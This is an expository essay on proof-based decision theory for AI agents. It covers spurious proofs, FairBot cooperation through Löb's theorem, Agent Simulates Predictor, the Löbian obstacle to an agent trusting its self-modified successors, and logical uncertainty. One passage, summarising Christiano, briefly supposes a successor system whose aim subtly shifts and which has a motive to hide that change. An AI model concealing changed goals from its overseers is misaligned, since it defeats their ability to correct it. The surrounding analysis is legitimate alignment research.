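Adding a chicken rule to this agent helps only if the rule checks the actions in the right order. If the rule checks action 2 first and PA is inconsistent, the agent takes action 2, because PA proves that it does not. Taking action 1 therefore implies that PA is consistent, so action 1 provably yields 10, and the agent takes it. If the rule checks action 1 first, PA still proves that action 1 yields 0, and the agent gets only 5. The order of the checks makes no difference in the plain five-and-ten problem. The later Troll Bridge problem relies on the same connection between an action and the consistency of the agent's own logic.

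The repairs also protect only the agent that uses them. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always chooses Low, in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. They use their best-first procedure to find which action would have been best for that program. PA proves that the program does not choose Medium, so it also proves that if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it names Medium as the best action. The procedure picks good actions for itself, but it fails as a general definition of the best action available to an agent, which is what its designers wanted.

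### Whether uncertain hardware would help

Real machines fail, so no agent can be certain that its hardware will do what its code says. This seems to imply that every action keeps some small probability of being taken, so the agent can always consider what would follow from it.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt that this is enough. First, if an agent is 95% certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem with working hardware, and it reasons about that case separately, Löb's argument still goes through in that case. Second, even when uncertainty makes a question about an untaken action meaningful, the answer can be absurd. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects the right path to go badly, because a damaged agent does many other things badly too. If it always goes left for that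 reason, it hasn't learned whether the right path would be bad for an undamaged agent.

The idea does work in the simplest case. If a fault only swaps one bill for the other, the agent receives $10 whenever it takes the $10, whatever the reason. The difficulty returns when the agent has copies. One reader of the 2011 post proposed treating every agent as having a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. Another objected that the agent's copies would then have to fail together, which is not realistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

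If each twin independently has a 2% chance of acting at random and both otherwise cooperate, then under the payoffs given earlier, an agent that cooperates can expect 1.98. An agent that defects must have suffered a fault, but its twin probably has not, so it can expect 2.98. If both twins normally defect, the expected payoffs are 0.02 for cooperating and 1.02 for defecting. In both cases defecting yields exactly 1 more, just as in causal decision theory. Independent faults therefore remove the agent's advantage in games against copies of itself.

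Simply replacing proofs with accurate probabilities doesn't help either. A reader of the 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A module that estimates the probability of mathematical claims gives 99% to "action 1 leads to 1" and 99% to "action 2 leads to 5". The agent takes action 2, which makes both claims true. Scoring the module on how much probability it gives to false statements would not reveal a problem with either estimate.

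In August 2014, Benson-Tilsen found a related difficulty in the probabilistic version of updateless decision theory. An agent that knows too much about its own beliefs may give an action probability 0, which again leads to division by zero. The probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule, which is to take any action whose probability is 0, may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal in the framework he considered. He took these difficulties as "some small evidence" that a logically omniscient agent has to cripple its self-knowledge, and as one motivation for a theory of logical uncertainty. At least one of the researchers who later worked on logical induction had therefore already connected spurious proofs with the need for probabilities.

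## The cost of searching for proofs

The agents that handle spurious proofs most cleanly use a halting oracle, which no computer can contain. Someone who objects that proof-based agents depend on too much searching may have any of three complaints in mind:

- The cleanest theorems assume an oracle or an unlimited search.
- An agent with a limited search may finish it with nothing proved.
- An agent that lacks a proof has no graded opinion to act on, such as a judgement that an action will probably pay $10.

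### When the search finds nothing

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls the limit on proof length a magic constant because nothing in the world's code determines it. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the proof it needs. An agent with a halting oracle needs no limit, and the post shows that if PA proves some action is best, the agent takes it.

The oracle does not guarantee that such a proof exists. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent gives up. One reader suggested counting such an action as worth 0. The post's author agreed this would work but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal, because these cases often arise in games between players who are not alike.

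*A model of UDT without proof limits*, from 2012, replaces the fixed limit with one that the agent calculates. The agent searches until it has proved a payoff for every action, and notes the length L of the longest of these proofs. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L symbols for one showing that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action, as under the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the best payoff it has proved.

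In a simple world, 10^L symbols are more than enough for the natural proof that taking the $10 bill yields $10. If the agent's first proof about that bill were spurious, the second search would reveal the conflict and the agent would take the $10. As with the chicken rule, this conflict cannot arise if PA is sound.

This agent needs no oracle, but it fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one, and it searches forever if some action has no provable payoff. It is also too slow to be practical, since even when L is only 100, it has to check every proof of up to 10^100 symbols.

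A proof-based agent's lack of degrees of belief matters most when a proof exists but the agent cannot find it within its search limit. Suppose a bet pays $10 unless a certain very distant decimal digit of π is 7, in which case it pays nothing. Refusing the bet pays $5. A person who cannot calculate the digit would probably give the bet a 9 in 10 chance of paying, value it at $9 and accept. A proof-based agent that cannot calculate the digit within its limit can prove only that the bet pays either $10 or nothing, and it cannot treat $10 as more likely. One forum reader suggested that agents should look for provable lower bounds on payoffs instead of exact values. The agent could then compare its options, but it would refuse the bet because the lower bound is $0, less than the $5 for refusing.

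### FairBot and the 2014 cooperation result

The best-known result about proof-based agents comes from a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing. The payoffs are the same as in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

Researchers had known since the 1980s that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But such a program defects even if its opponent's code differs only by an extra space. Two programs that instead run their opponents to see what they will do would run each other forever.

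Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    else:                          return D
```

If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is not obvious because mutual defection also seems consistent with their code. Let A be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the claim that the second cooperates with the first.

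1. From the source codes, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B, which would make both programs cooperate. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates itself. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. It even works for some FairBots with incompatible axioms. A FairBot that reasons from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent will cooperate with one that reasons from PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

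The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies how AI systems might cooperate, pointed out that the proof works the same way whichever outcome is good for the players. If each program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, Löb's theorem implies that two copies both defect.

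FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would give FairBot a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against CooperateBot.

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that PA is consistent to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency.

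Even with an unlimited search, FairBot misses some chances to cooperate. A variant called WaitFairBot reasons from stronger axioms than PA and cooperates only if those axioms are consistent and prove that its opponent cooperates. PA cannot prove that the stronger axioms are consistent, so FairBot finds no proof that WaitFairBot will cooperate, and both defect. Barasz and colleagues report that for any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a WaitFairBot with axioms strong enough that the two fail to cooperate.

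### Critch's version with a limited search

Barasz and colleagues introduced FairBot as a program but proved their theorems about formulas of arithmetic, with no limit on proof length. They acknowledged this "bait-and-switch" and justified it by saying that logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) worked out the bounded case in detail. His program FairBot_k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects.

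Two copies of FairBot_k defect if k is too small for any useful proof. They cooperate when k is large enough, but most people expect them to defect even for a huge k, such as 10^100. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to cooperate first, so both searches seem bound to reach the limit without finding one. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Critch had got it wrong himself.

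In fact, the copies cooperate once k is large enough. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a claim about the number k. Critch's theorem applies when there is a limit f(k), growing fast enough with k, for which PA proves

for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

PA then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For a proof system that is easy to check by machine, Critch expects "fast enough" to mean only growing faster than the logarithm of k.

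To apply the theorem to FairBot, let p(k) be the claim that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. So □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k. The proof-length limit here is k, which grows much faster than log k, so by the theorem p(k) is true for every k above the threshold.

The logarithm comes from how Critch adapts the usual proof of Löb's theorem. That proof uses statements about what is provably provable, and each such step lengthens the proofs involved, so in a bounded version Critch has to show that they still fit within the limit. He proves the key self-referential statement for all large k at once. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the symbols needed to write k down. In binary, a million takes only 20 digits. For large enough k, the proofs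 therefore fit well within the limit.

Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different search limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must search through longer proofs when the other program's code is longer. All such pairs cooperate once both limits are above some threshold.

Critch's result answers the complaint that cooperation between FairBots requires an oracle, but it doesn't show that the search for a proof is small enough to run. He proved that the bots cooperate once their limit on proof length passes some threshold, but he didn't calculate the threshold. His result also concerns the length of the proof, not the time needed to find it. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a proof about two programs would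 be longer than 100 symbols. A cleverer search might find particular proofs much sooner, but the theorem doesn't supply one. Barasz and colleagues had already conceded that even the bounded programs might need intractably long computations, and that their theorems showed that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

Oesterheld likes the proof-based work but wondered which real programs anyone can prove things about. Filan thought the work was meant to model agents that have good beliefs about each other, even if those beliefs aren't proofs, in the hope that something like Löb's theorem still holds. Oesterheld read it the same way. Critch's theorem only partly supports this hope, because his agents still need a complete proof before they cooperate.

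### Agent Simulates Predictor

A faster computer would speed up these searches, but in the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, extra computing power leaves the agent worse off. This is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take one or both of two boxes. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor has concluded that the agent will take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

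If the predictor runs the agent's code, a proof-based agent with a halting oracle takes only the second box, because PA can prove from the world's code that doing so pays $1,000,000 and that taking both boxes pays $1,000.

Gary Drescher proposed a case in which the predictor can't run the agent but understands its design well enough to reason about it. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. After doing so, it treats the contents of the second box as settled and takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the second box contains. The predictor can work this out, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000.

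*Example decision theory problem*, a 2011 post by Slepnev, introduced a formal version of the problem. His predictor has less computing power than the agent but stronger axioms, so it can quickly prove some facts that the agent can prove only slowly or not at all.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, from May 2015, compares a similar failure with a case in which the agent succeeds. In each case, one side searches without limit for proofs in PA, and the other does a limited search for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. The agent searches payoffs from best to worst, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent does.

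| Predictor | Agent | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | one box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | both boxes | $1,000 |

The agent that uses ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills the second box exactly when the agent takes only that box. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove which action the agent takes by writing out the whole run, and ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true. The agent finds no proof that any action pays $1,001,000, but it does find a proof that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000.

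When the two sides swap methods, the predictor runs the finite search, so the agent can prove what the predictor did. If the second box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, the highest payoff on its list, so it takes both. If the second box is empty, the highest payoff it can prove is $1,000, again for taking both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the second box empty.

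Giving both the agent and the predictor an oracle doesn't solve the problem. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* describes a version, based on an idea it credits to Jessica Taylor, in which the predictor has a halting oracle and the agent has a more powerful one that can settle questions a halting oracle cannot. The agent still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It does so because it can calculate what the predictor will do but lacks the axioms to prove that the predictor is reliable, so limits on search are not the cause.

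A commenter on the May 2015 post noted that one could defend the agent's choice, since its axioms do not prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still worried that the agent proves that taking one box would pay nothing and does not prove that it would pay $1,000,000.

Another defence is that the problem is unfair. On a common view, a decision problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a 2019 forum discussion, raised the difficulty that this predictor can foresee the choices only of sufficiently simple programs. One participant had defined three classes of fair problems and found that this problem fit none of them. Another imagined a long series of rounds, with the predictor learning from earlier ones. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy whatever the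 source code, which makes the problem look fair.

The discussion also covered a bargaining game with the same problem. Two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A human who knows that the other player is an excellent predictor writes 9. The other player foresees this and writes 1, the best reply to 9, so its skill at prediction costs it money. The payoffs depend only on the numbers the players write, so the result is hard to dismiss as a product of unfair rules.

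One response to Agent Simulates Predictor is to have the agent decide before it works out the prediction. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if it finds a proof that the agent takes only that box. Suppose also that the agent stops searching for proofs much sooner than the predictor does. If the agent takes only the second box, a record of its short run proves that it does, and the predictor has time to find that proof. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box. With a longer search, it would have taken both and received $1,000.

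This again requires a magic constant, a limit on the agent's search. The agent must search long enough to find the argument for taking one box but stop early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, and the right limit depends on the predictor. Forum participants also devised versions in which the agent cannot stop early. In one, the agent must submit a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice. In another, the rules of the problem are encrypted, and the simulation is the decryption key. Researchers later tried a related approach with logical inductors, in which the agent chooses its policy using beliefs from an earlier stage of its calculations.

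### Objections to the idea and to its first versions

A weakness of the first formulations was that they needed an oracle. Critch showed that programs could cooperate without one, and *A model of UDT without proof limits* removed the need for one in simple choices between payoffs, though with weaker guarantees. Proof search still took too much computation to be practical, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition of good decisions, not a program to run. Speed was also a weak reason to prefer logical induction, which is itself far too slow for practical use.

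An agent that acts only on proofs has no degrees of belief, however fast it searches. A faster search would settle more questions, but until the agent proves or refutes a claim, it treats that claim the same way whether the evidence for it is strong or absent. Even with an oracle for provability, the agent would have no basis for judging claims that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes.

Extra computing power causes the failure in Agent Simulates Predictor, so this problem is also about more than the amount of computation that proof search requires. But replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough to solve it. Drescher's argument requires only that the agent become certain of the prediction before it chooses, and an agent that reasons with probabilities would be just as certain after simulating the predictor.

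## Why a proof-based agent cannot fully trust its successor

An agent may be able to rewrite its own software or build a more capable program to take over its work. It must then judge decisions it cannot foresee, because a successor whose every move it could predict would be no smarter than the agent itself. A proof-based agent faces a difficulty here called the Löbian obstacle, which remains even if no proof is spurious and the agent has unlimited computing power to search for proofs.

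### Where the proof breaks down

Let A be an agent that must avoid some disaster. A takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe, and otherwise shuts down harmlessly. It is considering handing over to B, a faster program with the same axioms and the same rule. B looks like an ideal successor, but A cannot prove that B is safe:

1. A can see from B's source code that B takes an action b only after finding a PA proof that b is safe. So PA proves "if B takes b, then □(b is safe)".
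2. A needs "if B takes b, then b is safe", for every action b open to B.
3. The missing link is "□(b is safe) → b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this link only if it already proves that b is safe.

For a safe action, A can avoid this problem by finding the proof itself, which means doing B's thinking in advance. For a dangerous action, even that doesn't help. Suppose B could press a button that provably causes the disaster. B would press it only if PA also proved the button safe, and then PA would be inconsistent. A person who trusts PA can therefore conclude that B will never press the button, but A cannot, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. If B's search has a length limit, A can prove in PA that B won't press the button by writing out the whole search, but this repeats all of B's work.

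The gap remains even if B is an exact copy of A. If A leaves itself switched on until tomorrow, it is also handing over to a program with A's axioms, and it cannot prove that this is safe. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano asks why an agent without this kind of trust should believe even that its own continued existence is valuable.

A system becomes inconsistent if it is repaired by adding axioms which state that whatever it proves, with these new axioms included, is true. The enlarged system proves □P → P for every sentence P, where the box refers to its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every P, including 0 = 1.

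### Trust that runs out

An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms than its own. Let PA₁ be PA plus the axiom □P → P for every sentence P of arithmetic, where the box still means "provable in PA". An agent that reasons in PA₁ can complete the argument above for a successor that reasons in PA, but not for one that reasons in PA₁. Trusting a PA₁ successor would require PA₂, which adds the corresponding axioms for provability in PA₁, and so on.

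An agent that uses PA₃ can therefore build a successor that uses PA₂, which can build one that uses PA₁, which can build one that uses PA. That last agent cannot approve a successor that also acts on PA proofs. Starting with PA₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand generations instead of three, but the sequence still ends.

Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of an agent meant to improve itself. For example, PrudentBot can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but a descendant left with PA alone could not.

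### The 2013 draft on tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a draft paper, which Yudkowsky announced in June 2013 in the forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. Christiano and Mihaly Barasz had helped refine the work at a workshop in November 2012.

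Yudkowsky wanted something like proof because small risks add up over a long series of self-modifications. If each of 1,000 changes carries an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is about 37%. Testing each change on sample problems leaves a risk of this kind. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the thousandth proof adds no new risk. Yudkowsky limited the argument to certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development, when the changes take place inside a computer chip, which is highly deterministic.

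The draft showed that technical methods can avoid the obstacle. One such method, due to Benya Fallenstein, uses axioms that mention an unspecified whole number κ. The agent acts only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. For every claim φ about κ, there is an extra axiom:

if κ > 0 and these axioms prove φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose the agent takes one harmless step to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The successor will act only if it proves that nothing goes wrong for κ steps, and from this the agent can conclude that nothing goes wrong for κ − 1 steps. Including the harmless step of building the successor, that makes κ steps in total. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve another in the same way, without the axioms ever getting weaker.

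These axioms do not prove 0 = 1, because they are true whatever number κ stands for. They are trivially true when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is n, then everything they prove is also true when κ is n, and that is what they state when κ is n + 1. The method suits goals such as "no disaster ever happens", which can be checked for each finite number of steps. The agent still cannot prove outright that everything its successor proves is true.

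Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they had only partially addressed the underlying puzzles. They extended their formalism to deterministic worlds that the agent knows only in part, but had only a "very crude" extension to probabilities and expected payoffs. Probabilities are a problem because probabilistic reasoning, unlike logic, is not monotonic. A proof that a successor is safe remains a proof whatever the agent learns later, but new evidence can reduce a 99% probability of safety to 10%. Their draft also left open how an agent with limited computing power should choose a successor. Such an agent cannot find the best one, and a rule that accepts any good-enough successor is too weak.

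A commenter on the announcement saw no reason to expect this model to be relevant to real systems. The commenter argued that one could equally model a self-improving AI as a national economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions, and that there might be billions of other models just as likely. Yudkowsky compared his work to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. He thought that such a description was far from a working chess program, but that anyone who couldn't give it was confused about chess.

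The comparison is a good reason to study simplified problems, but it doesn't show that proof is the right simplification. In chess, the perfect player and the practical program follow the same fixed rules. The dispute was over whether a self-modifying AI would reason about its successors in anything like the way A reasons about B, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not be certain the analogy held.

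### Whether people face the same obstacle

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, made a more technical version of this objection in late 2013 while commenting on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. The post's examples of overdue discoveries included a system for probabilistic reasoning about self-reference that Christiano had worked on. Supporters of that work usually argued that Löb's theorem makes it hard for purely logical systems to reason about their own future behaviour, so probabilities were worth trying.

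Steinhardt doubted that Löb's theorem would be an obstacle for AI. People predict their own behaviour without being stopped by the theorem, and he had seen no argument that AI would be different. Programmers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no general method can do so for every program. He suggested that an AI could restrict itself to successors that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every transition that might occur between groups, and check that none leads to trouble.

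Fallenstein replied that the obstacle is Löb's theorem, not the lack of a general method for analysing programs. Detailed checks may work for the first successor, but that successor could build a second, and so on to a millionth, designed by a predecessor far more intelligent than the original. Nobody at the start of the chain could follow the millionth design. They would have to argue that it is safe because its maker builds only safe successors, having itself come from a maker that builds only safe successors. Löb's theorem blocks this general form of argument.

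Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough for repeated self-modification. Fallenstein's example was a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to make itself superintelligent, through billions of mostly small changes, without losing its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation either to end up with very different values or to stop making changes because it could not be confident enough in them. People have never done anything like this, so their success at predicting themselves is weak evidence that the same methods would stay reliable over so many changes.

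Steinhardt and Fallenstein narrowed their disagreement to whether there is likely to be a form of reasoning that resembles human reasoning, is not subject to Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt tentatively thought so, while Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely. Fallenstein also admitted being unable to describe a real self-rewriting AI that runs into the obstacle, because nobody could yet describe a real general AI.

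Christiano defended the problem in that discussion, arguing that nobody had a formal account of the reasoning "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", whether or not people find it hard to predict themselves. His essay on stable self-improvement is more sceptical about the problem's practical importance.

In the essay, Christiano imagines an AI that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. One of those quantities is the value of building a particular successor, so the AI would not predictably overvalue or undervalue the successor and would need no separate theory of trust. He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, people could safely leave it to such an AI.

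Christiano also disputes that there would be billions of changes. Ten successive improvements of 30% make a system more than 13 times as efficient, by which point the earlier design work is obsolete, so he puts the number of changes in the tens in the most extreme case. Developers could save up small changes and release them together once they add up to 30%, which he estimates would slow progress by less than 25%. At each release, the old system could watch the new one at work. The worrying errors are those that leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended but subtly change its aim and give it a motive to hide the change. He thinks this kind of error is probably much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

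If Christiano is right about the number of changes, the argument from accumulated risk is much weaker. Ten changes, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk, leave a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But the later systems will make their own changes, so there will be more than ten. His main argument also assumes an AI that already has accurate estimates and the right values. This leaves open Fallenstein's worry about whether a reasoner can accurately estimate the risk of rare failures in a mind more capable than its own.

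### What probability changes

Christiano thinks people trust themselves because experience has shown them to be fairly reliable, not because they have an axiom of self-trust. He thinks an agent should treat its own judgements much like those of wise colleagues, as strong evidence that further evidence can outweigh. This is weaker than the trust A needed, since A had to be certain that whatever B proved was true.

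Löb's theorem does not block this weaker trust. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to an April 2013 post by the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. In PA, proving that any PA proof of P would be correct is already enough to prove P. With probabilities, an agent can expect its successor to be right about P and still have no idea whether P is true, just as a person can trust a calculator before seeing its answer.

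Self-reference causes trouble for probabilistic reasoners as well. Let X be the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50%". An agent that knows it gives X a probability of exactly 49% also knows that X is true, and should be certain of it. An agent that knows it gives X 50% or more also knows that X is false. So no agent can both follow the rules of probability and know its own probabilities exactly. Christiano does not find such cases especially worrying. If he learned that he gave X 49%, he would change his mind, because learning what one believes can be new evidence. That is sensible, but a formal theory still has to specify how well an agent can know its own beliefs.

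The Löbian obstacle was therefore a good reason to stop requiring proof before every action, but not to give up logic. The agent must still reason about what its successor, a program, will do, and logic is still the language for stating those questions. "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", a 2013 draft, had already named probabilistic agents as the more important unsolved case. Researchers later combined logic with probability in logical inductors, and proved a theorem about the trust that logical inductors place in their own future beliefs.

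An agent that trusts its own future beliefs does not necessarily trust its successor's decisions. In November 2024, Demski advertised for help with the tiling problem in *Seeking Collaborators*. He described the problem, without mentioning proofs, as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. Under the 2025 paper's definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. Armstrong had removed an objection but had not shown that any probabilistic agent has this trust. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of it for two versions of updateless decision theory.

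In the first version, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation. If its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, it has no reason to prefer a plan that includes modifying itself. The proof is easy because the agent has already decided everything its later self will do, so it never has to trust a decision it cannot predict.

In the second version, the agent makes each decision when it arises, and knows only that its later self will follow the same decision rule. The result is closer to the original problem but needs much stronger assumptions. The agent must rate its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Each self-modification may change only one response and may not force any further modification,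 so the theorem does not cover the long chains that concerned Fallenstein. Demski and colleagues think a realistic version needs a theory of logical uncertainty. They start from logical induction, but have not yet proved such a theorem for an agent that uses it.

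## Why ordinary probability does not cover unproved mathematics

The obvious way to give an agent degrees of belief about programs is to apply the ordinary rules of probability to mathematical sentences. Logicians call a distribution that obeys these rules coherent. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states the rules in three lines. With P(φ) for the probability of a sentence φ, they are:

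- A trivial truth such as "0 = 0" has probability 1.
- Equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ.

The third rule only splits the probability of φ into two parts, the probability that φ and ψ are both true and the probability that φ is true and ψ is false. If φ and ψ are both "0 = 0", the rule becomes 1 = 1 + P(0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0), so a contradiction has probability 0.

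Suppose a reasoner is certain of PA's axioms, and let T be any theorem of PA. A proof of T uses finitely many axioms. Let A be the claim that those axioms all hold, so P(A) = 1. Since A implies T, "A and not T" is a contradiction and has probability 0. By the third rule, P(A and T) = 1. T is at least as probable as "A and T", so P(T) = 1.

This argument applies however long the proof is, so a theorem whose shortest proof would fill the observable universe gets the same certainty as 1 + 1 = 2. The assumption that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience. Since PA can prove what any halting program outputs, a coherent reasoner who accepts PA is also certain of the output of every program that halts.

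A short program can calculate the 10^100th decimal digit of π. It would eventually halt, although nobody could wait for it to finish. PA therefore proves which digit it is, and a coherent distribution gives that digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. Most people would give each digit 1/10. Yuan points out that they do so even though nothing about the digit is random and nobody had proved by 2016 that the digits of π are evenly spread. A coherent reasoner would value the earlier bet on a digit of π at either $10 or nothing, not $9.

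Mathematicians often estimate the probability of statements they have not yet proved or disproved. Before testing whether a large number N is prime, they can reasonably put the probability at 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a 100-digit number. Coherence rules out this estimate too, because Peano arithmetic (PA) settles whether any given number is prime, so the probability must be 0 or 1.

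A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, such as the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent distribution amounts to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to settle every sentence. In a September 2015 announcement by MIRI, Garrabrant described a common approach that assumes logical omniscience and assigns probabilities only to sentences the axioms leave undecided. This approach doesn't help an agent that needs to know what a program will do. A coherent agent that knows its own code also faces the problem of dividing by zero again when it compares its actions.

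### Numbers without logic

One could avoid certainty about theorems by dropping the requirement of coherence. An internal reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) noted that the axioms of probability alone do not require theorems to have probability 1, and that only coherent distributions must meet this condition. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed. One can name one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave them completely uncorrelated, because "the variable names are only labels". However, a distribution that does this is no use for reasoning about logical claims.

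A probability distribution can assign 70% to "this program outputs an even number" and, independently, 70% to "this program outputs an odd number", just as it could for two unrelated coin tosses. It then gives a 49% chance that the output is both even and odd, and learning that the output is even leaves "odd" at 70%.

Researchers therefore needed to weaken coherence without losing all of it, for example by requiring it only across a restricted set of logical steps. A talk from outside MIRI, *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), objected that a person's ignorance of mathematics need not follow any such restriction, and that none of these proposals explained how the agent should make decisions.

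MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) describes two kinds of pattern that a good reasoner should notice, logical and statistical. A reasoner that notices logical patterns gives mutually exclusive claims probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows which is true. One that notices statistical patterns gives a probability of about 10% that a distant digit of π is 7, unless it has better information.

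MIRI released two papers in April 2016, each of which achieved one of these.

### Respecting logical relations

In 2012, Demski proposed a program that revises its probabilities forever and becomes coherent only in the limit. But coherence in the limit does not restrict the probabilities at any particular time. The program can give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof, then switch to 1. Its probabilities for a claim about a long calculation may therefore be nonsense until the calculation is finished.

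Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, closed this gap by testing the program on a different sentence at each stage. Write Mₙ(φ) for the probability that a program M gives to φ at stage n, where later stages allow more computation. Consider sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that some other program can write out quickly, reaching the nth in a time polynomial in n. M is inductively coherent if:

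- Mₙ(0 = 1) approaches 0.
- Mₙ(φₙ) approaches some limit whenever each sentence in the sequence provably implies the next.
- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1 whenever it is provable, for every n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

M must assign a probability to a new sentence at each stage n, often before a proof can be found, because the length of the proofs may grow much faster than n. For example, let f be a program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs for ever, depending on its input. As n grows, the probabilities M assigns to "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "neither" must approach a total of 1, even if f(n) always takes too long to compute by stage n.

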